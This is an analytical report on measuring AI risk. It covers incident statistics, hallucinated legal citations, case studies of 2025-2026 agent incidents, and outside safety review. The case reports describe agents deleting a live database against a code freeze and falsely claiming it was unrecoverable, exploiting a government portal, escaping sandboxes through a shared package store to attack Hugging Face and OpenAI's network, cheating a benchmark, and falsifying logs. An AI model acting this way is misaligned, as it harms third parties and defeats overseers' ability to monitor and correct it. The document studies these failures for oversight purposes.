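Partial automation could be worse than both manual driving and full automation if the driver is not paying attention. Suppose a driver meets 1,000 hazards. Driving without help, she crashes at two of them. A partly automated car deals with 990 and leaves ten to her. If she is alert and handles 95% of those, she can expect half a crash on average, which is better than driving alone. If she is looking at her phone and handles only half, she can expect five crashes. A fully automated car that fails at one hazard in 1,000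 would crash once.

| Arrangement | Hazards left to the driver | Share she catches | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1,000 | 99.8% | 2 |
| Partial, attentive driver | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Partial, inattentive driver | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Full automation | 0 | – | 1 |

In this example, the partly automated car beats unaided driving only if the driver catches more than 80% of what it misses, and the fully automated car only if she catches more than 90%. Partial autonomy can therefore be the worst arrangement, depending on how often the system fails and how attentive the supervisor remains. A low failure rate may itself make people less attentive.

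Nobody has measured these quantities well enough in real traffic to say where today's partly automated cars fall. There is even less evidence for office agents, because Anthropic's logs record whether a user approved an action but not whether the user read it. An auditor could test whether users read the actions they approve by slipping a few plainly wrong ones into the approval queue and counting how many people refuse them.

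### Why the more autonomous group can look safer

Even perfect incident counts could be misleading, because people choose which systems to make autonomous. A car company removes the safety driver after the car has performed well, and usually starts in a city with good weather. An office manager lets an agent handle meeting invitations alone before letting it handle the payroll. In both cases, the more autonomous system tends to have fewer incidents for reasons unrelated to its autonomy. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here the difficulty of the work, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

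Suppose a company gives its agents 20,000 tasks in a year. Some are routine, such as scheduling meetings, and some are sensitive, such as changing a customer's bank details. An employee approves each step on half of the tasks, and the agent works alone on the rest.

| | Approved at each step | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Incidents on routine tasks | 2 (0.1%) | 18 (0.2%) |
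| Sensitive tasks | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents on sensitive tasks | 160 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| All incidents | 162 of 10,000 (1.6%) | 58 of 10,000 (0.6%) |

The agents that work alone have just over a third as many incidents per task overall as the others, but only because they get mostly routine work. They go wrong twice as often as the others on routine tasks, and also twice as often on sensitive ones.

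If agents did everything alone, the company would have 382 incidents a year, 22 on routine tasks and 360 on sensitive ones, compared with 220 now. If an employee approved every step, it would have 191. A manager who relied on the bottom row would wrongly expect letting agents do everything alone to result in only about 116.

The bias could also make autonomy look more dangerous than it is, if a company gave its agents the most freedom on work that was too fast or complicated for people to follow. Comparing agents that do the same kind of task would correct for bias in either direction, much as Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the streets its cars use. This would require recording the type of task and the level of approval for every job, including those where nothing went wrong.

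### Invented citations in court

For hallucination, observation serves a different purpose, which is to show what happens when someone relies on a false statement. Tests can easily produce these errors but can't show their consequences. Courts keep unusually good records of such cases.

The best-known early case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Since then, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin has kept a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025 and was growing by a few cases a day. Lawyers and people representing themselves each account for a large share of the filings.

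Sanctions include warnings, fines, referral to a professional body and the loss of a filing or a claim. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it.

That detail matters more than the number of false quotations, because someone who looked up the cases would have found the problem. Suppose a tool invents a citation in 50 of every 1,000 legal memos. A firm that checks every memo but misses 2% of the false citations will file one false citation. A firm that checks only one memo in five will file about 40. Both firms use the same tool with the same hallucination rate, so the difference in damage comes from how much they check.

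A better tool can even increase the number of false citations a firm files. If a new version invents citations in only 1% of memos, but the careful firm stops checking, it will file ten false citations where it used to file one. Onnasch and colleagues found this weakness in automation generally, and it limits what can be predicted from a hallucination rate. An insurer covering a law firm would learn more by asking who checks the citations than by asking which model the lawyers use.

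Courts are also better than most places at catching these errors. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up each case, and the judge may do so too. Nobody checks the answer for a tenant who asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord has to give. If the answer is wrong, she may move out too early and never learn of the mistake.

### False answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), to find out how often AI assistants answer questions about the news incorrectly. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current events, in 14 languages, and graded about 3,000 answers.

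They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes faults other than hallucination. The most common fault, in 31% of answers, was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading reference. About 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information and invented details. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death, an answer that was correct when its training data were collected.

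Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. These products have all changed since, so the ranking is probably out of date. The graders worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism. Their judgements on whether a source supports a claim are fairly easy to check, but those on whether an answer gives enough context leave more room for opinion.

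The broadcasters know how many answers they graded in the audit, so they can calculate a rate, but they don't know whether anyone acted on a false answer. Charlotin's database records real consequences, but nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. Dividing his total by all court filings wouldn't give a meaningful rate, since most of them may have involved no AI.

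### What would make the records comparable

Without that number, even a steep rise in cases is ambiguous. If reported cases double in a year while lawyers' use of AI triples, the rate per use has fallen by a third. Judges may also have become more suspicious, and the people who run a database will hear of more cases once it has attracted publicity. The database also undercounts, because it omits false citations that both the judge and the opposing lawyer missed, which are the ones most likely to have influenced a decision.

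Reports about agents have the same bias. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and it will look worse if it publishes them. An insurer that set premiums by the number of disclosed incidents would charge companies more for monitoring closely and publishing what they find.

Driving avoids much of this because the law requires companies to report crashes and because the distance driven is known. An equivalent rule for agents would require companies to report every serious incident and the number of tasks, sorted by type and by how much a person had to approve. Anthropic's studies suggest that a developer can already estimate most of this for its own products. It can't for agents its customers build, because it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same task, so those customers would have to report too.

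## Case reports: what went wrong in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

Incident counts show how often agents go wrong only if the number of tasks is also known. A detailed report on one incident can still show how a property of the system led to harm and which safeguard failed. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough for this. In one, a coding agent deleted a customer's database. In the other three, OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on an Australian government site, broke into the company Hugging Face, and took over parts of OpenAI's own network.

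### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had told it to show him every proposed change first. It deleted his live database anyway. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed recovery was impossible.

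That claim was false. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got his data back. Hallucination played no known part in the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent.

Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and committed a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These statements are weak evidence of the cause, because a model can give a false account of its own decisions. The agent's access to the production database explains more. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from that database and that this "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform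 Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Apparently the freeze depended entirely on the agent following instructions. If Replit had kept the agent away from live data, the database would have stayed intact even when the agent ignored the freeze.

### A search for public statistics

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was supposed to find published statistics showing how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When the normal route failed, it exploited a weakness in the Medicare statistics portal and opened internal files, but no individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*.

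Nobody stopped the agent because nobody noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing its models' past activity, though TechRadar also gives July as the date. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, roughly three months after the intrusion. The Australian government disclosed the intrusion to the public later that month, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Emails and texts that came out afterwards revealed delays within the government as well, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

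OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI had not written to the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Few companies that use agents could afford this, so similar incidents elsewhere may go undetected.

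### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access, but they could all install software from the same internal package store.

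Agents used the store to leave one another messages and later to reach the internet. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

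The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags as soon as they had them.

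The agents' instructions clearly allowed them to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help with cheating and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

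OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package store. They rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

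This account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start of the period, but nearly all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later, and their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

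Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and it locked the agents out on 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, while investigating something else.

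By then the attack was long over. Most of the agents had stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, before Hugging Face locked anyone out. The investigators could not determine why, so chance may have limited the damage as much as any safeguard did.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's own network

On 19 July, agents in further ExploitGym runs gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's cloud systems. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used access material that earlier agents had left behind. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. More than two hours later, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, and they were still extending their control almost five hours after the alert. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

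People noticed this intrusion on the day it happened, unlike the one in Australia, but too late to protect the credentials. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have hacked other organisations' websites, according to Information Age, though the company told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites.

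### The eight properties in the four incidents

In the table, a property "contributed" if the harm would probably have been smaller had that property been different. For a protective property such as alignment, this means that its absence contributed. "Controllability" means whether people could stop the agents or undo their actions once they knew about them.

| Property | Replit | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | OpenAI's network |
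|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Present; role unknown | Present; role unknown | Present; slowed the investigation | Present; role unknown |
| Interpretability | Absent; role unknown | Absent; role unknown | Absent; role unknown | Absent; role unknown |
| Autonomy | Present; contributed | Present; contributed | Present; contributed | Present; contributed |
| Hallucination | Present; could have made the loss permanent | Unknown | Present (doubtful); contributed | Unknown |
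| Alignment with intent | Absent (doubtful); contributed | Absent; contributed | Absent; contributed | Absent; contributed |
| Frontier capability | Unknown | Unknown | Present; contributed | Present; contributed |
| Independent safety review beforehand | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Controllability | Present | Unknown | Present (doubtful) | Present (doubtful) |

Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction to freeze changes, but the public record does not show whether it disregarded the instruction or lost track of it. Losing track of it would be a failure of competence more than of alignment.

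The mark for hallucination in the Hugging Face incident depends on how broadly the term is defined. The agents falsely told one another, as fact, that the scorer would check their methods. They inferred this from a real paper, so the error was closer to a wrong conclusion than to a fabrication such as an invented court case. Without this false belief, they would have had little reason to attack anyone.

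Frontier capability clearly contributed at Hugging Face, where the agents had to find previously unknown software flaws. The other two cases suggest that agents can do damage without it. Deleting a database doesn't require rare skill, and Kwon's description of the Medicare breach implies that a weaker model might have been able to carry it out.

In these incidents, people had more trouble noticing the agents than stopping them. OpenAI began stopping the tests within a day of the July alert, but found another copy from the same model family still running on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that lost their access to Hugging Face and decided to wait for it to return.

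No mark for independent review is possible without knowing who examined each model beforehand. The outside review that OpenAI describes came after the attack.

### Whether opacity played a part

Opacity and interpretability have the same marks in every column because all four systems ran on large language models. These two features cannot explain why these agents caused trouble when other agents built on such models did not.

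In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought, so the evidence was readable while the attack was under way. The attack went unnoticed mainly because nobody was reading them. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and had not extended it to all its research tests. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has the benefit of hindsight about what the monitor should have looked for, but its claim fits what Wijk and colleagues read in the transcripts.

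Opacity hindered the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took time to find. The agents under investigation had also falsified some records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although these falsifications seemed to be small trials. If the model's reasoning had been harder to read, the investigators would have lost their best source of evidence about why the attack happened.

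### What the incidents have in common

Weak containment is the clearest common factor in these incidents, but not all of them involved broad permissions. Replit's agent could change live data directly. The ExploitGym agents had fairly narrow permissions on paper and escaped through a service that OpenAI had provided for a harmless purpose. To spot that danger, an auditor would have needed to check what each permitted service could reach, as well as read the list of permissions.

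A second factor is that the agent could not complete its task as intended. In Australia, the agent could not get the statistics by the normal route. In ExploitGym, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

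This is stronger evidence than the rest of the case because it comes from comparing agents with different tasks in the same test. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Both results come from one test and mostly from one model, but they suggest a practical check. Before deployment, testers could give an agent some impossible tasks and see whether it reports failure or looks for a way around the rules.

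Pursuit of a score was central to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's later review of the model's training found that cheating and unauthorised probing of its surroundings increased during training, and that some of this behaviour earned rewards. This supports the concern that reward hacking on harmless tasks can lead to worse behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several rare conditions at once. There is no sign that pursuit of a score played a part in the Replit case.

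The setting also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and software that its customers' agents use, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. If this result holds up, the same model can be far more dangerous in its developer's own tests than in the finished product, and rules that apply only from release would not cover the riskier period.

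### What incident databases add

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor publicly collect such cases. Both give each event a stable entry, so researchers can look for similar cases. The AI Incident Database also attaches press reports, so researchers can see who made each claim. The Replit entry, for example, includes The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which attributes the story to Lemkin instead of presenting it as established fact.

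Entries can also preserve early mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-written summary, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. An insurer estimating the cost of such incidents from that entry would record a total loss, but the lasting damage was much smaller.

Press reports often lack the details that matter most for risk indicators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so databases will probably have this information for only a few large incidents.

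### Why cases cannot establish a risk indicator

Even perfect entries would leave out the agents that caused no trouble. If 80% of all agents had weak containment, the chance that four unrelated incidents would all involve such agents would be 0.8^4, or 41%, even if containment made no difference. If only 30% did, the chance would be under 1%, and coincidence would be an unlikely explanation for four out of four. Nobody has published the real share. The four incidents are also related, since three come from one company and two from the same test.

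Dramatic cases also attract more attention. An attack by hundreds of agents on a well-known company led to two long technical reports, while Vanlightly mentions only in passing that Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Incidents like the file deletion may be far more common. A list of famous cases would therefore exaggerate the importance of frontier capability, because failures by ordinary agents are rarely dramatic enough for anyone to investigate.

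Hindsight affects how people rate containment. On 7 July an auditor would have found that the ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access, that monitoring software was running and that engineers had just rebuilt the package store, and might reasonably have rated containment as strong. Anyone rating it today will call it weak, because the agents escaped. To test whether containment predicts incidents, researchers would have to rate systems using documents written before the outcome was known, and include similar systems from which no agent escaped.

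## Field evidence on independent safety review

Reviewed AI systems could cause less harm than unreviewed ones for three reasons. Reviewers may find faults, which the developer then fixes. The prospect of review may make developers more careful beforehand. Or careful developers may be more willing to have their systems reviewed, in which case the review itself did not cause the difference.

Suppose 50 developers are careful and 50 are careless, and each sells one product. Each year, 2% of the careful developers' products cause a serious incident, compared with 10% of the careless developers' products. If 40 careful developers and 10 careless ones commission a review, and the reviewers find nothing, reviewed products will still have a much lower incident rate (3.6%) than unreviewed ones (8.4%). An insurer could sensibly charge the reviewed developers less. But a regulator who saw the same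 figures and made review compulsory would prevent no incidents, and the insurer would no longer have a reason to offer the discount because every developer would have a review.

Researchers could separate these effects by choosing at random which developers face a stricter review. Nobody seems to have done this with AI systems, but economists have done it with factories.

### A randomised trial with polluting factories

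Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

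Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system. They chose the auditor for each plant in the new system at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were among the closest to the colleges' readings. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

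Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of all readings to 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

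The trial's figures also show how much a regulator could learn from a clean reading. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were really over the limit. Among those that auditors reported as clean, the share was still at least 34%. Under the new system it could have been as low as 8%, compared with 39% of all readings. (These calculations assume that auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist.)

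Pollution fell too, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.4. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

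Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit.

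Because the assignment was random, these results cannot be due to careful factories choosing better auditors. However, both groups had to submit audits, so the trial compares two ways of organising audits and does not show that review is better than no review. The researchers also introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported rose sharply when this began.

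AI review resembles the old system in that developers usually choose their testers, often pay them and have some influence over what the testers publish. Factories also knew the audit dates in advance and could run their cleaning equipment on those days, much as a model that detects a test can behave better during it.

Other differences make the Gujarat result harder to apply to AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, but testers of AI systems often disagree about what to measure, and most have no limit to compare their results with. Few regulators can yet punish an AI developer for a bad result, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories'. On the other hand, only a few organisations test frontier models, and a scandal could ruin one of them, which might give them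 more reason to report honestly. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but say recent American experience suggests it isn't enough on its own.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI systems, with much weaker incentives. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while using a tool that the audit shows to be biased.

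For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports. The law applies only if a hiring tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might therefore be breaking the law, using no such tool, or interpreting the law narrowly enough to exempt itself, and a job applicant can't tell which.

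The city's own enforcement also missed potential violations. City officials examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to the comptroller's December 2025 audit.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the audits. Their findings, published in 2024, suggest that the problems went beyond enforcement. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that made the tools, and people disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. None of these studies measured whether audited tools became less biased, and they show that the law produced too few audits to find out.

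### What outside testers have found in frontier models

Outside testers of frontier models have found faults that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with hidden instructions to the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

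Testers have also warned developers about a model's behaviour before its release. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version after further training. In the simulation of unrequested attacks discussed earlier, AISI also found a problem with GPT-6 Astra that had not appeared in OpenAI's simulation of everyday programming.

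These cases are good evidence that outside review can find real faults. They can't show how often it does, because most public information about testing before release comes from developers, who have more reason to describe faults they fixed quickly than faults they didn't fix.

### Who gets access, who pays and who can block publication

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the most useful comparison of testing arrangements. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected public documents and sent developers a questionnaire. Four developers described outside testing of their leading models in some detail.

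| Developer and model | Deepest access described | Payment to testers | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Pre-release versions, with the full chain of thought | Not specified | Testers may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their findings |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | A version without refusal training or filters | Offered to all; some decline | Testers need approval to publish pre-release results |
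| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | A version without safety filters | Yes | Google writes the summary and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | A version without refusal training or filters | Not specified | Not specified |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The institute found no public mention of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral commissioning such testing, and no details about it in the documentation for xAI's model.

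Outside testers' access is better than one might expect, but OpenAI and Google gave no tester more than three weeks of continuous access, which leaves little time to look for rare failures. OpenAI's outside testers also finished only after the model was in wide use inside the company. A model can do serious damage before its developer releases it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Payment is probably a smaller problem than control. OpenAI and Google say that payment never depends on the findings, and CAISI, AISI and METR have no financial ties to OpenAI. A tester may still hope for more work, as the Gujarat auditors did. Ownership can be a more serious conflict of interest. In 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI, one of the testers it used.

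A developer that controls publication can mislead readers even when its testers take no money. If ten testers examine a model and the developer publishes only the eight favourable summaries, readers will get a misleading picture even though every summary is accurate. Some government testers also prefer not to publish their full findings, according to OpenAI. OpenAI lets testers publish without approval if they independently test the public version, but by then the model is already in use.

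Similar restrictions apply to individual researchers who look for ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new method that works on almost any harmful request, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to defeat GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, but they can lose their reward if publication puts users in immediate danger.

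Outside testing of a model is different from an outside review of the developer's own tests. A reviewer would check whether the developer ran its dangerous-capability tests properly, reported the results accurately and drew reasonable conclusions from them. The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies and found no mention of such a review for any company's leading model. So a statement that outsiders "tested" a model doesn't mean anyone has verified the rest of its safety report.

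### How little developers disclose

Many developers publish no safety results for others to verify. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases (3.6%). The result was available by launch for only nine models (1.1%). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

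The firm counted any specific result for a named model, such as a test of toxicity or resistance to jailbreaks, but ignored general claims that a company had tested a model for safety. This definition does not require the tester to be independent, so the share of releases with a published outside review could be much lower than 3.6%.

Companies may have tested the other models and kept the results private, so the figures don't show that those models are untested or dangerous. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. SemiAnalysis provided no comparable figures for American developers, so its report can't support a claim that Chinese companies disclose less. Several American companies do, however, publish safety reports for their major models. SemiAnalysis also found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and don't require developers to publish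 risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

### Grading companies instead of systems

The *AI Safety Index* also gives each developer an overall grade. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades.

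| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Z.ai and Alibaba have nearly the same score.

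The main objection to the index is that it grades companies and what they disclose, which may be weak evidence about a particular system. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* argues that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use and are more useful for judging suppliers than for ranking products.

The index's own data support this objection. One of its indicators is HELM Safety, a set of Stanford University tests that cover harmful requests and social bias. Alibaba's model had the highest score of the eight tested, at 0.98, ahead of OpenAI's at 0.97 and Anthropic's at 0.96. Z.ai's model came first on a second Stanford test, which measures whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. Yet Alibaba and Z.ai both received a D−. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's test results from its developer's grade, though such benchmarks have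 weaknesses of their own and these scores don't prove that the two models are safer.

Disclosure is harder to separate from safety. The four companies that didn't answer the questionnaire have the four lowest scores. They may be less careful, or they may have lost marks partly because the experts had less evidence about them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures.

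Some indicators measure opinions more than safety. For example, companies gain credit for endorsing a statement that the Future of Life Institute itself organised in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe.

Even a perfect measure of company conduct would not cover how customers use a system. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that Anthropic received the highest grade while facing questions about a reported link between its technology and an American strike that hit a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system.

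The ranking could also reflect wealth and experience. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the top three companies might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been doing this the longest, but he declined to speculate about which. An insurer can therefore reasonably use the index to choose questions for a supplier, but nobody has shown that companies with higher grades have fewer incidents.

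### What the new rules would have to require

Several American laws and pledges would make outside review more common. The trial in Gujarat is useful for judging them because factories there already had compulsory audits by certified auditors, who could lose their licences for false reports. Even with these safeguards, a clean audit under the old system was very weak evidence of compliance.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to state how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by stating that none were involved. To be useful, the statement would have to name the evaluators and describe their access, their findings and who could edit those findings.

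The Illinois law goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must receive unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

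This is the strongest of the new rules. The fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. A state agency could close this gap by assigning auditors, perhaps for several years at a time so that they can learn a developer's systems.

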